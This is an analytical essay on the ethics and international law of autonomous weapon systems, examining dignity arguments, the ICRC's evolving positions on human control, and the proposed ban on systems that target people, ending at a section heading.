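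In their reply, also called *Robots and Respect*, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2016) called the distinction between AWS and accepted weapons "illusory". Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), defended the idea that some means of war are evil in themselves. He rejected the common explanation that such weapons are evil because they cannot spare civilians, since an army can put anti-personnel mines in a fenced and marked area. He also doubted that suffering makes them evil, because accepted weapons cause terrible suffering too. According to Skerker and colleagues, who include Jenkins and Purves, he held that a weapon can be evil because its use fails to acknowledge the humanity of its targets. Skerker and colleagues were not persuaded, because the weapons they would call evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel in a way that AWS need not be.

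Mutilating a corpse is a serious wrong even though nobody feels the cruelty, which supports Sparrow's general point. But he still has to show that launching an AWS is more like mutilating a corpse than like firing a shell at people one cannot see. His only support for that is the convention, which is not yet firmly established.

### The victim or the killer's attitude

In its 2018 report, the ICRC describes the wrong as AWS undermining the dignity of the people they target. In the next paragraph, it asks what this way of using force reveals about the "underlying attitude to human life". Sharkey cites a report for Germany's Böll Foundation that separates two similar ideas, the duty of those who kill to base the decision on human judgement and the right of those who die to have had a chance to appeal to their enemy's humanity.

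The supposed right is hard to defend because so few people in war have ever enjoyed it. Someone whom a sniper shoots from a kilometre away cannot appeal to anyone. It is also unclear how a weapon could take away dignity. Sharkey illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt. We say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, but also that every prisoner had a dignity nobody could take away. The usual solution is to distinguish the dignity that humiliation can damage from the dignity that people have simply as human beings, which is the basis of their rights. A soldier who dies instantly from an unseen weapon suffers no humiliation, so the first kind is not damaged. An AWS cannot destroy the second kind, so if it offends against it, the fault must be that someone failed to respect it.

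If the fault is a matter of attitude, however, the choice of weapon does not determine whether it is present. A sniper may despise the people he kills, while an officer using an AWS may worry about whether the limits she set on it were tight enough. Sparrow's appeal to convention helps answer this objection, because an act can have a public meaning whatever the person doing it feels. Someone who fails to shake a mourner's hand at a funeral gives offence even if he was only distracted.

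The two readings are compatible, since an insult is both a fault in the person who makes it and a wrong to its target, even if the target never hears of it. This seems the most defensible form of the dignity argument, but it raises the question of how serious the wrong is. Most people would rather suffer a silent insult than lose a child, though they have good reason to resent the insult.

### Permission to kill

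Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later offered their own argument, although two of them had earlier denied that AWS were different. They argue that soldiers who kill each other in battle do not wrong each other because each gives the other permission to attack, in return for the same permission. In their account, soldiers can only give this permission to someone capable of having duties, and having duties requires understanding what a human life is worth. They think a machine cannot understand this because it has no life of its own to value or fear losing.

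The officer who launches an AWS also cannot pass on to it the permission to target enemy combatants, just as an accountant whose client lets him see her financial records cannot assume he may send them to another firm. On this view, combatants never agreed to let a machine target them, so an AWS wrongs every combatant it targets, however accurate it is. Skerker and colleagues compare using an AWS to sending an army of trained dogs or children.

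Skerker and colleagues' account deals well with soldiers who fire in haste, because it requires only the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not a person uses it on a given occasion. In 2021 the ICRC wrote that human agency requires "effective human deliberation", without which there is no recognition of the victim's dignity. Someone who shoots at a figure in a doorway within half a second has hardly deliberated about the person standing there. If respect required deliberation each time, a good deal of ordinary shooting would violate dignity. The soldier at the doorway, who may be haunted by the shot for years, still has the capacity that Skerker and colleagues require, as does a missile officer on a submarine.

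But they concede that a simple AWS is only a tool, and that its user does the targeting. Their argument therefore leaves out mines and probably most AWS in use today, whereas the ICRC holds that its ethical concerns apply regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. The argument also oddly implies that a weapon becomes objectionable as it gets better at telling soldiers from civilians. It requires a machine with enough agency to target someone but too little to have duties. Anyone who agrees with Heller that an AWS only carries out its user's instructions will deny that such a machine exists. Their account also fits volunteers best, and they leave aside the more complicated case of conscripts.

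*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* defends nearly the opposite view, that the use of an AWS meets the basic standard of respect if, and only if, the weapon acts as a responsible combatant would. If a soldier and a machine had the same information, held fire at the same moments and finally shot the same man, both attacks would show him basic respect according to this paper. According to Skerker and colleagues, only the soldier's attack would, even though the machine behaved identically. No test of the weapon could settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every fact about how it behaves.

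Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, restates the dignity objection as an objection to non-conscious things committing violence against conscious beings. If consciousness is the relevant difference, that would explain why a machine that perfectly imitated a human might still be unacceptable. But bullets are not conscious either, so the objection also has to show that the machine, rather than its user, commits the violence. Nor would the objection apply to a conscious machine, though probably few opponents of autonomous weapons would prefer to be hunted by one.

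### Fewer civilian deaths

Some campaigners rely on dignity because their other arguments may not last. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that if the objection to AWS is that they cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, the weapons become acceptable once they can. They recommend putting dignity first. Sharkey recommends combining dignity with other kinds of argument, because the concept is ambiguous and AWS are not the only weapons that violate it. Sharkey's advice seems safer for a campaign, but Rosert and Sauer are right that only an objection to the manner of killing would still hold if the technology improved greatly.

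The main ethical argument for AWS is that they would be more precise and reliable than soldiers, and so would harm fewer civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has supported it with evidence that some American soldiers behaved badly in Iraq. One could accept that AWS offend against dignity and still think that saving lives matters more. Jenkins and Purves go further and argue that respect itself can favour AWS. They think that if an army is permitted to send soldiers to do a job, but could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending AWS, then sending AWS is consistent with respect. In a note to their reply, they wrote that machines would quite likely outperform soldiers eventually, and cited AlphaGo and Watson, two programs that had beaten human champions at games.

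This is a serious challenge to the dignity argument because it appeals to the same value. The civilians who would otherwise die have dignity too, and an army that could easily spare them but chose not to would show little regard for it. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* applies similar reasoning to the people an attack is meant to kill. Imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly of their wounds, without effective medical care, and a weapon that killed at once might be less degrading.

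Sparrow answers that the standard for avoiding deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians is perfection. Soldiers who wrongly kill two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse themselves because others kill three. We can demand perfection of soldiers because they are free to hold their fire, even if they seldom achieve it. This is a good answer for deliberate or careless killings, but many civilians die from honest mistakes, and no one can simply order soldiers to stop making those. If AWS made fewer such mistakes, Sparrow's standard would give no reason to prefer soldiers.

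He also considers what civilians might want. Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, because the army did much more damage. Sparrow says that such a preference amounts to coerced consent, since the civilians are choosing between two threats they did nothing to bring about. That shows that their preference could not justify an attack. But if one of the two attacks is going to happen anyway, respecting the civilians should include considering which one they would rather face.

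### The ICRC's two replies

In 2018 the ICRC answered that a weapon's precision depends on its design and on how people use it. An armed drone can hit exactly the spot its operator chose and still kill the wrong people if the information about the target was false. Claims that autonomous weapons would reduce the risk to civilians therefore depend on the context, and remain contentious without supporting evidence. The ICRC says the concern about dignity is more universal and does not depend on context.

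The first part of this reply is sound. A ship's defences fire at missiles over open water, so their use there doesn't show that AWS would be safe for the inhabitants of a town. This matters more now than in 2018, because ICRC (2026) reports a trend towards looser constraints on where armed forces use such weapons and against which targets. But the reply doesn't rule out that the evidence will favour AWS in some contexts.

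The second part does not defeat the argument from results, because a reason that applies in every case may still be weak in all of them. There is always some reason to keep a promise, but most people would miss a lunch appointment to take an injured stranger to hospital. The ICRC would have to say how much dignity weighs against lives, and it does not. It also does not treat the concern as equally strong in every context. It calls the type of target perhaps the most important contextual factor in the same report, because the ethical concerns are most acute when a weapon targets people.

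In its 2021 background paper, the ICRC argued that because people use both autonomous and other weapons, the right comparison is between people using weapons whose targets they choose and people using weapons whose targets they do not specifically choose. It was responding to defenders of AWS, who compare the machine with a soldier and say it will be "better than humans" at complying with the law. The ICRC argued that AWS worsen any difficulty people already have in foreseeing and limiting the effects of an attack.

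This correction matters because much of the technology that might make AWS accurate could also help a person who chooses the targets. An AWS should therefore be compared with a well-equipped human operator, not a frightened nineteen-year-old with a rifle. Suppose that, among 1,000 civilians, a human operator would mistake 100 for fighters and recognition software would mistake 40. If a weapon could fire only when both identified someone as a fighter, and their mistakes were unrelated, it would endanger about four civilians. People tend to defer to machines, so the number would be higher in practice, but even an operator who approved every target the software proposed would endanger no more civilians than the 40 endangered by the software alone. The weapon would also miss more real fighters, which armies would care about.

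Sparrow observes that a weapon that has to contact a human operator loses two of the main military advantages of autonomy, speed and the ability to work where communications are poor. The ICRC's comparison is therefore strongest where a person could choose the target and an army would leave that person out only for convenience. It does not settle what to do when nobody can operate a remote-controlled weapon and the alternative to an autonomous weapon is a cruder one.

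The ICRC also claims that AWS weaken precision, because their users know less about what they will hit, and when and where. The ICRC uses "precision" to mean how exactly the user has specified the target, while defenders of AWS usually mean how often the weapon hits what it should. A user could know very little about each strike and still cause fewer wrongful deaths, for example if the weapon's sensors captured the target in more detail than an operator's blurred video feed. The ICRC has good reasons to doubt this in a crowded town, where people's legal status changes quickly. But its statement that AWS increase the difficulties rather than reduce them is a prediction, and the ICRC gives no figures to support it.

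Neither reply addresses a case where the prediction is wrong. Suppose a mortar crew on a farm is shelling a town. Jamming has cut the link to remote-controlled drones, so the commander can either order an artillery barrage on the farm or send an AWS to find the crew. Good evidence suggests that the barrage would kill six civilians and the AWS two. If the commander chooses the barrage, the mortar crew will die by a human decision to fire on that place at that moment, which may be worth something. But it is hard to believe that this is worth the deaths of four more civilians, whom the gunners will not have considered as individuals either. A defender of dignity could say that the commander should use neither weapon, but then the mortar crew would keep killing people in the town.

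In this case, the argument from dignity gives the commander a reason to regret using the AWS, but not a sufficient reason to refuse. States might still forbid AWS even there, because an army allowed to use them on the farm would soon use them in places where they killed more civilians. But that reason depends on how armies behave, not on dignity, and someone who cared only about results could accept it.

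## What ethically sufficient human control would require

The ICRC's 2018 standard for distinguishing acceptable uses of AWS from unacceptable ones is a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the consequences of a specific attack. The ICRC offers this standard as the ethical meaning of "meaningful", "effective" and "appropriate" human control, the terms used by different states. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) thought that the ambiguity of "meaningful human control" helped diplomats talk to each other, but that someone still had to work out what the term requires.

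### Why the standard leaves out dignity

The ICRC ties its standard to agency and moral responsibility but not to dignity, perhaps because it thinks dignity needs no separate test. It writes that keeping human agency in a decision to use force is itself an acknowledgement of humanity. On that view, an officer who has really decided on an attack has also shown the target the respect he is owed, and an AWS could be acceptable even against people if the officer's decision were closely enough connected to the attack. But if Sparrow is right that sending a machine to kill someone is an insult in itself, closer control does not help, because an officer who limits the weapon to ten minutes of operation has still sent it.

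The ICRC seems to allow for Sparrow's view. At the end of its report, it adds dignity to agency and responsibility, and says that the three together might rule out AWS that target people. The standard would then govern how closely users must control an AWS, and dignity would bear on whether they may use one against people at all. This division is reasonable, but it means that someone could meet the ICRC's standard and still wrong the person the weapon kills.

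### Predictability

The ICRC lists several factors that strengthen or weaken the link between a user's intent and the result. Some mainly reduce the risk of a bad outcome, and others make the attack more fully the user's own decision. Risk is also an ethical matter, and the ICRC notes an argument that creating an unreasonable risk is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. But a limit can make a weapon much safer without making each attack any more the user's own decision.

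A more reliable weapon malfunctions less often and so endangers fewer people, but its user makes no more of the decisions than before. Predictability also affects risk, but it matters for the user's decisions too, because nobody can intend a result they have no idea of. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the ICRC distinguishes between knowing how a system works and knowing what the outcome will be. For example, the user of a landmine knows that it explodes under enough weight, but not who will step on it.

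The ICRC's own test case is a weapon that attacks combatants very predictably. Whether it meets the standard depends on what its user can predict. If users know only that whoever dies will be a combatant, their connection to any particular death is loose, and by this standard that is what is wrong. Better sensors would make mistakes rarer but would not fix this, because users would still know no more about the next target.

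If the user could also predict which combatant the weapon would kill, where and when, the objection from agency would no longer apply, and anyone who still objected would have to argue from dignity.

### Weapons that keep learning

Some machine-learning systems learn only from training data before deployment, while others keep learning in the field. If a system has changed since it was tested, the ICRC considers the link between human intent and outcome effectively severed. It also finds it difficult to see how a legal review could ever approve such a weapon.

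Although soldiers also keep learning after their training and commanders cannot see inside their heads, a soldier who does something unexpected can explain why and take the blame. If a weapon's behaviour drifts, the only person who could answer for the attack is a user who did not know what they were activating. So this factor matters for agency and responsibility as well as for risk.

A system that stopped learning before it was tested is a less clear case. Engineers may not know how it matches a camera image to a type of target, but they can measure how often it is wrong, which may be enough to manage the risk. An error rate is not enough for someone who has to justify an attack. A user who does not know what the software responds to cannot say that it fired because the target was an armoured vehicle, only that the software classed it as one.

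### Time, area, environment and task

The ICRC contrasts a weapon that flies for ten minutes with one that loiters for two days. The longer a weapon waits, the more the situation can differ from the one its user had in mind. Duration matters mostly because of this risk, so in deep sea where nothing changes, two days might be little worse than ten minutes. But a time limit also forces someone to decide again. If an officer has to renew an attack every hour after looking at the latest information, a two-day operation involves 48 decisions instead of one.

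Limits on area affect agency more directly, because a small enough area may contain only the target the user wants to hit.

Controls on the environment almost entirely address risk. Armed forces can use an AWS where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out with fences, warnings and exclusion zones. This may do more than anything else to prevent wrongful deaths, but it does little for enemy soldiers, because a user who sends a weapon into a desert without civilians may still not know which soldiers it will find. The ICRC reports a suggestion that autonomy may be more acceptable in deep-sea warfare, because there are few civilians and the surroundings are simple. Of these two features, only the simple surroundings help preserve human agency, by making the result easier to foresee.

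Many people think that a weapon's task matters. In the Open Roboethics survey, 85% of respondents said that AWS should not serve "offensive purposes". But armed forces can later use a defensive weapon to attack, and the law applies the same rules to offensive and defensive uses. Defensive weapons can also target people, as a sentry gun on a border does. Defence makes an ethical difference when the target's behaviour already gives the reason for shooting at it, as with a missile heading for a ship.

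### Supervision and the off switch

Supervision serves agency more directly than any other factor, because a supervisor can call off the attack on a particular target. According to the ICRC's 2019 report, a supervisor needs an understanding of the situation, enough time to act, and a communication link or physical controls. Without an off switch, uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike can last indefinitely, as it does with many mines.

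People are also bad at supervising machines. After Patriot air-defence systems shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the commander in charge asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". More staff may help. The researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed a formula for the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

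people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people, which removes much of the saving in staff that autonomy offers.

Even good supervision usually gives the supervisor only the power to veto an attack. If the supervisor falls asleep, the attack goes ahead, whereas a weapon that needs approval would not fire.

### The ICRC–SIPRI study of June 2020

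The Patriot quotation and the staffing formula both appear in a study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), based on a workshop in 2019. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorted the factors into three kinds of control:

- control over the weapon's parameters of use, such as its types of target, its area and time of operation, its effects, and fail-safe mechanisms;
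- control over the environment, such as keeping civilians out of the area;
- control through human–machine interaction, meaning that people can supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off.

They expected that nearly every use would need all three, in a mix that depends on the weapon, the place and the user.

They also compared three grounds for requiring control. The legal ground is that the law of war requires value judgements in context, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive, and requires that users be able to limit a weapon's effects. Some experts at the workshop thought technology might one day meet these requirements, while others thought the law reserves such judgements for people however good the technology gets. Both groups accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum.

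The military argument for human control is that commanders want weapons that are safe for their own troops and fit their plans. Part of this argument is out of date. The study tries to show that computers cannot understand context by citing a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank and a 2012 blog post that said no computer could see why the bystanders were smiling. Current AI models can explain pictures like that. The military argument is therefore weaker now, but it still applies because these models can fail when an enemy sets out to deceive them.

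Boulanin and colleagues separate ethical concern about results from ethical concern about the process of deciding. They argue that an AWS adds "cognitive distancing", meaning that users understand less about the consequences of their decision as the gap in time and space grows. A drone pilot may be physically further away than the user of an AWS, but still sees and chooses the target.

The three grounds overlap a good deal, since lawyers, soldiers and ethicists all want predictable effects. Boulanin and colleagues add that ethics may demand further constraints, such as limits on the type of target. They also divide control into two requirements, that users be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and that they exercise judgement and intent in using force. This is clearer than the 2018 standard, which does not separate the two. Users can be reasonably certain that a weapon will kill only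 combatants and still fail to exercise judgement and intent in using it.

Boulanin and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that if one kind of control is weak, the others can become more important. This works for risk, because a good fence can protect civilians from a weapon nobody is watching, but it works less well for agency, because a fence cannot replace a person's decision about whether to attack. They partly concede this when they write that measures to reduce unpredictability would meet only some of the concerns about process.

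### One loitering munition, three uses

Suppose a loitering munition homes in on the radio signature of one type of military radar. The figures below are invented to show how the factors combine.

| | Narrow use | Middle use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Protect an aircraft about to pass | Protect a three-hour air raid | Wear down the enemy's air defences |
| Time | 10 minutes | 3 hours | 48 hours |
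| Area | 4 km² | 40 km² | 400 km² |
| Matching radars | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Environment | Empty desert | Farmland | Towns |
| Chance per hour of an important change at each site | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Recognition software | Fixed, 2 errors in 1,000 tests | Fixed, 2 errors in 1,000 tests | Still learning, error rate unknown |
| Supervision | One operator, 20 seconds to abort | One operator for five munitions | None |
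| Chance that the officer's information is out of date for at least one site by the end | 0.2% | 17% | Almost 100% |

An important change might be that the radar's crew surrenders or a family takes shelter beside it. If each of *n* sites has a chance *p* of such a change per hour, and the changes are independent, the chance of at least one change in *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). For the middle use, that is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%.

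The narrow use easily meets the ICRC's standard. The officer knows which radar the munition will attack and why. The radar's crew may die, but a person has decided to attack them. The attack ends when the reason for it no longer applies, and an operator can still stop it.

In this example, extending only the duration of the narrow use, from ten minutes to 48 hours, would mostly add risk, raising the chance of outdated information from 0.2% to 38%. Enlarging only the area, so that it contained twelve radars, would raise that chance to just 2% but would weaken the officer's agency, because the officer would no longer know which radar the munition would strike. Moving the single radar into a town would raise the chance to just 0.9%, though a mistake there could kill many more people.

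When the munition is used over a wide area, the officer can't predict which radar it will hit, when it will strike, or who will be nearby, and nobody can call it off. The munition's software may also no longer behave as it did in tests. The ICRC's standard must rule out this use if it rules out any.

The middle use is debatable. The officer has a reason that covers all three radars, but one operator for five munitions is far short of the eleven people in Murphy and Burke's formula. If the officer checked all three sites and renewed the attack every hour, the chance of outdated information would never exceed 6%. With that change and an operator for each munition, this use seems acceptable. Even without an exact threshold, the standard helps to compare these uses and find ways to improve them.

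### Approving a target in seconds

Software can also propose targets to a person, who approves or rejects each one. This arrangement is common, but the definition of an AWS does not cover it. The ICRC's 2019 report cites a SIPRI survey that found 49 existing weapon systems that fit the ICRC's definition of an AWS and 50 that use automatic target recognition to advise a human operator.

Suppose software proposes 100 targets and is wrong about ten. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each finishes in 33 minutes, while a proper check of five minutes each would take more than eight hours. If the analyst approves all 100, a human has approved every strike, but the strikes are the same ones the software would have made alone.

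In 2018 the ICRC warned that over-reliance on such software "would diminish the meaning of the consequent human decision", especially if nobody checked its output against other sources. Boulanin and colleagues went further, writing that if people rubber-stamp the machine's calculations, such systems could be autonomous weapons "masquerading" as remote-controlled ones.

The analyst's approval is in some ways closer to the attack than the decision of an officer who uses an AWS narrowly, because the analyst intends to strike a particular target at a known place and time. But the officer has thought about the attack and can give a reason for it, while the analyst can say only that the target was on the list. A close connection in time and place is therefore not enough, because without a reason of their own the analyst cannot answer for the attack in the way the ICRC's idea of moral responsibility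 requires.

In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC accepted that decision-support systems can help armed forces comply with the law, for example by collecting information about where civilians are. It insisted that the systems should support human judgement, not replace it, and warned that someone who launches an attack solely on the software's output acts as a "human rubber stamp". It recommended that developers let users challenge the output, and that they test how people interact with a system as well as how the system performs. It wanted to rule out some uses, including in the command and control of nuclear weapons, but not to ban decision-support systems in general.

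In June 2026 the ICRC restated this view and wrote that a decision-support system that feeds a weapon is not an AWS "where there is a human decision-maker". This leaves open whether the analyst with 20 seconds counts as a decision-maker. The ICRC had proposed a better test in 2024, under which a treaty would not count human inputs as "human intervention" if they do not materially affect how the weapon selects or engages targets. Under that test, a weapon that needs human approval only as a formality would be an AWS.

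This test would be hard to apply by counting rejections, because good software would give people little to reject. Armed forces could instead plant false targets among the proposals in exercises, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to check that screeners are alert. The share of false targets an analyst catches would show whether they are making decisions or only pressing a button. Slower systems may also help. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina suggests that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed, although that would give up some of the speed that makes them attractive.

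### Control as a principle behind the rules

The ICRC's March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* presents human control as a principle that should guide how states write and interpret a treaty on these weapons, "even if 'human control' is not explicitly included as a requirement".

The ICRC reasons from the law of war, which requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack. This does not always mean controlling the weapon itself at every stage. Because users can control the effects in different ways, the ICRC proposes a set of narrower rules. These would ban some AWS and limit where, when and in what situations an AWS operates, and how many times it can engage a target. People must be able to supervise it and switch it off as far as feasible. An AWS that nobody can switch off must be able to destroy or neutralise itself,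 and have a back-up that deactivates it.

Boulanin and colleagues thought that specifying the criteria for human control in technical detail might be difficult, and perhaps counterproductive, and that limits on particular weapons and uses would work better. In road safety, for comparison, drivers should be able to stop in time, but the police mostly enforce speed limits, because they can measure speed. Investigators could likewise tell from a weapon's records that it had operated for four hours when its limit was three, but they could not measure whether an officer's intent had been "sufficiently" close to the result.

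The ICRC's proposal contains no figures for time, area or number of engagements, so states or commanders would still have to choose them. The principle could help them choose, because it states the purpose of the limits. It could also help with uses that stay within every limit but are still not under human control, such as an officer launching 50 munitions at once, each within its own permitted area and time.

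The ICRC's public appeals remain broader than its proposed rules. On 18 November 2026 it called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". The principle in the 2024 submission mainly concerns control over effects, which corresponds to the certainty that Boulanin and colleagues required. Their other requirement, judgement and intent, has no clear counterpart in the proposed limits on AWS that attack objects. An officer could comply with all of those limits without having decided, in the ICRC's 2018 sense, on the attack that followed.

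## The 2021 position and the ban on targeting people

The ICRC wants a ban on AWS that attack people, and proposes limits on time, area and supervision for those that attack objects. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, announced this position to diplomats on 12 May 2021 in an online speech, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. Until then the ICRC had left open whether limits on AWS should take the form of law, policy standards or shared practice, but it now asked for binding law.

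### Three recommendations and their grounds

The ICRC set out its position in about two pages and explained it in a longer background paper. It recommended that states:

- rule out unpredictable AWS, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, "notably because of their indiscriminate effects";
- rule out the use of AWS to target human beings, "in light of ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" and to uphold the legal rules that protect civilians and combatants *hors de combat*;
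- restrict all other AWS, in order to protect civilians and civilian objects, uphold IHL and "safeguard humanity".

The suggested restrictions would allow AWS to target only military objectives by nature, keep them away from civilians, limit the time, area and scale of their use, and require supervision. They should prevent cases like the one Maurer described, in which civilian buses shaped like army transports trigger a weapon's sensor and the weapon starts striking every bus over a wide area while its user can do nothing.

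The ICRC starts from ethics only in its case for the ban on targeting people. It bases the ban on unpredictable AWS on customary law, which already forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC argued that some AWS would break this rule, because people who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot keep it away from civilians. A treaty would mainly clarify which AWS are already illegal. In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC compared using such a weapon to blind firing and said that some swarms would probably fall under the same rule, because their members can interact in ways no commander could foresee.

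However, the ICRC considers every AWS unpredictable to some degree, since the user never knows the exact target, time and place. A ban on "unpredictable" AWS therefore needs a threshold, which depends on how negotiators define the word "sufficiently". The ban on targeting people is easier to state. It covers any AWS designed or used to apply force against persons, so an army could not avoid it by using an anti-vehicle weapon against infantry.

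### How the argument changed after 2018

The two texts reach similar conclusions with very different degrees of confidence.

| | 2018 report | 2021 position and background paper |
|---|---|---|
| AWS that target people | Ethical concerns "perhaps precluding" them | "Should be ruled out" |
| AWS that target objects | Ethics might limit even these, depending on the risk to human life | Restrict them all |
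| What human agency requires | A close connection between intent and a specific attack | "Effective human deliberation" |
| Why armies have mostly kept AWS to objects | Ethics "may be one reason" | Ethics has "likely" had an influence |
| Form of the limits | Left open | Binding law |

In 2018 the ICRC wrote that the combined ethical concerns "could" have far-reaching consequences, "perhaps" including the end of anti-personnel AWS. By 2021 it had dropped both hedges. It had not published a new ethical argument in the meantime, and the background paper refers readers to the 2018 report for its ethical concerns about targeting people. A more important difference is that the 2021 recommendation also has a legal ground. The firmer conclusion may be justified, since two arguments that each fall a little short can be enough together. But the ICRC does not say whether it now thinks the ethical argument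 would be enough alone.

The ICRC also adopted views it had earlier attributed to others. In 2018 Davison wrote that "it is argued" that AWS undermine dignity. In 2021 the ICRC wrote in its own name that AWS aimed at people would reduce human life to sensor data, and that taking away human agency is dehumanising. It also made Leveringhaus's point about the freedom not to fire, this time without citing him.

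The change is only partial. The ICRC still uses the words "most agree" to introduce the principle that an algorithm should not determine who lives or dies. It then admits that those who agree do not always say what the principle should rule out, whether all AWS, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly. The principle therefore cannot by itself lead to the ban that the ICRC recommends, since someone could accept it fully and want to ban far more.

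The three ethical concerns also became more tightly connected. The 2018 report treats agency, dignity and responsibility in separate passages and describes them as linked. In the 2021 background paper they form a chain:

1. Human agency requires effective human deliberation.
2. Without deliberation, nobody has made a morally responsible decision.
3. Without deliberation, nobody has recognised the dignity of the people targeted or affected.

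This version is more economical because the ICRC no longer needs a separate theory of dignity. A person recognises the victim's dignity by deliberating about the attack, so objections to the concept of dignity weaken the argument less. But the argument now depends on what counts as effective deliberation. Suppose an officer spends an hour studying maps and reconnaissance photographs before sending an AWS against infantry in a wood. She has probably deliberated for longer than most soldiers do before they shoot. If that is enough, she has made a responsible decision and recognised the dignity of the men in the wood, and the argument gives no reason to forbid her attack. To justify a ban, the ICRC has to mean deliberation about the particular people who will die, but it does not say this, perhaps because artillery would fail the same test.

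Leveringhaus's point about restraint is a better answer to this officer's case. However carefully she thought beforehand, neither she nor anyone else can look at one of the men, see that he is praying or helping a friend, and let him live. The same is true of nearly every unsupervised AWS that targets people. It is less true if she watches a video feed and can switch the weapon off, but the ICRC's ban would cover that weapon too.

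The word "dignity" appears only twice in the main text of the background paper, and not at all in Maurer's speech or the short position, which diplomats are more likely to quote. The speech and the position use "humanity" instead. This was probably good diplomacy. States have accepted that word in the laws of war since the nineteenth century, and the Martens Clause protects people under the "principles of humanity", so a government can agree to safeguard humanity without first settling what dignity is. But "humanity" can mean humankind, humane treatment or the quality of being human. A ban that protects enemy soldiers needs the word to mean humane treatment, whereas "fundamental ethical concerns for humanity" sounds more like a reference to humankind.

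### Surrender, wounds and stolen rifles

The ICRC's legal argument for the ban does not depend on its argument about dignity. It starts from the rules that protect civilians and combatants *hors de combat*, which the ICRC thinks are hard to obey with an AWS for two reasons. People can join a fight, give up or react to a wound in so many ways that nobody could describe them all in a target profile. Their status can also change after the user activates the weapon but before it fires.

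The ICRC gave some examples in 2025. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base to sell them keeps his protection from attack. If he steals them to help the enemy, soldiers may attack him for as long as he is doing it. A sensor would detect a man carrying a crate in both cases. A soldier who lowers his rifle to surrender may move much like one who is about to shoulder it and fire. A wounded man might lie still, wave his arms in pain, or crawl towards the enemy to get help, which could look like an advance. When there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to presume that he is.

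A profile for people is therefore likely to rely on crude substitutes for their legal status. The British non-profit Article 36 made this point in a 2019 policy note, *Targeting people*. It compared AWS with American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. Critics complained that such patterns exposed civilians to attack for being men of military age. Even a sensor that reliably found firearms would not solve the problem, since many people who carry guns are not lawful targets.

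Objects that are military objectives by their nature change status much less. A warship that was a lawful target when the user activated the weapon will usually still be one three hours later. This matters because the user has to judge every possible strike at activation, when, in the ICRC's view, an attack by an AWS begins. The ICRC compares this to the law on mines, under which several rules apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

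The two obstacles in this argument are less independent than they seem. Fast changes are a problem because the profile cannot capture them. If a weapon could recognise surrender at the instant of firing, it would not matter that the soldier had still been fighting when the user activated it. The argument therefore depends mostly on what software can recognise, and that has improved a great deal since 2021. Software may soon be able to recognise raised hands or a motionless body, if it cannot already. The thief's purpose is much harder to recognise because it isn't visible in the scene, and a human observer would often miss it too.

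The ICRC replies that the law gives these judgements to people, however capable the technology. On that reading, even a weapon that recognised surrender perfectly would not satisfy the law, because its user would not have judged whether the target was protected. Boulanin and colleagues found that experts at their workshop disagreed about this reading. It also brings the legal argument close to the ethical one about who decides.

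The ICRC added another legal argument in 2025. The law forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An AWS that cannot recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers might violate this rule, especially in a swarm, where some weapons may strike soldiers whom others have already wounded. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten munitions attack 30 soldiers, and that the first five kill five soldiers and badly wound another five. A fifth of the 25 survivors are now protected. If each of the remaining five munitions picks a survivor at random, the chance that at least one of them strikes a wounded soldier is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

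A second salvo of artillery could also kill those wounded men, but the gunners would be aiming at a position where soldiers may still be fighting, while the munition selects a wounded man as its target. The law has long distinguished between the people an attacker aims at and those the attack happens to hit.

The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using an AWS against people would not carry a significant risk of violations, though it does not claim that every such attack would be illegal. A defender of AWS might propose a fenced strip along a front line, with no civilians for miles, where a weapon operates for ten minutes and does not fire at anyone with raised hands. Article 36 partly answers this by warning that once an army has declared such a zone, people inside it may have to prove that they are not targets, whereas the law puts the burden on the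 attacker. A deserter crossing the strip at night to surrender would be in this position.

Even so, the legal argument alone could lead to strict conditions instead of a ban. It justifies a ban if the acceptable cases are so rare, and so hard to tell from the others, that allowing them would do more harm than good. That is a reasonable basis for a rule, but it leaves out the people the ethical argument is mainly about. A healthy soldier who is still fighting when the weapon strikes is a lawful target, so attacking him does not violate the principle of distinction.

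### Soldiers inside a vehicle

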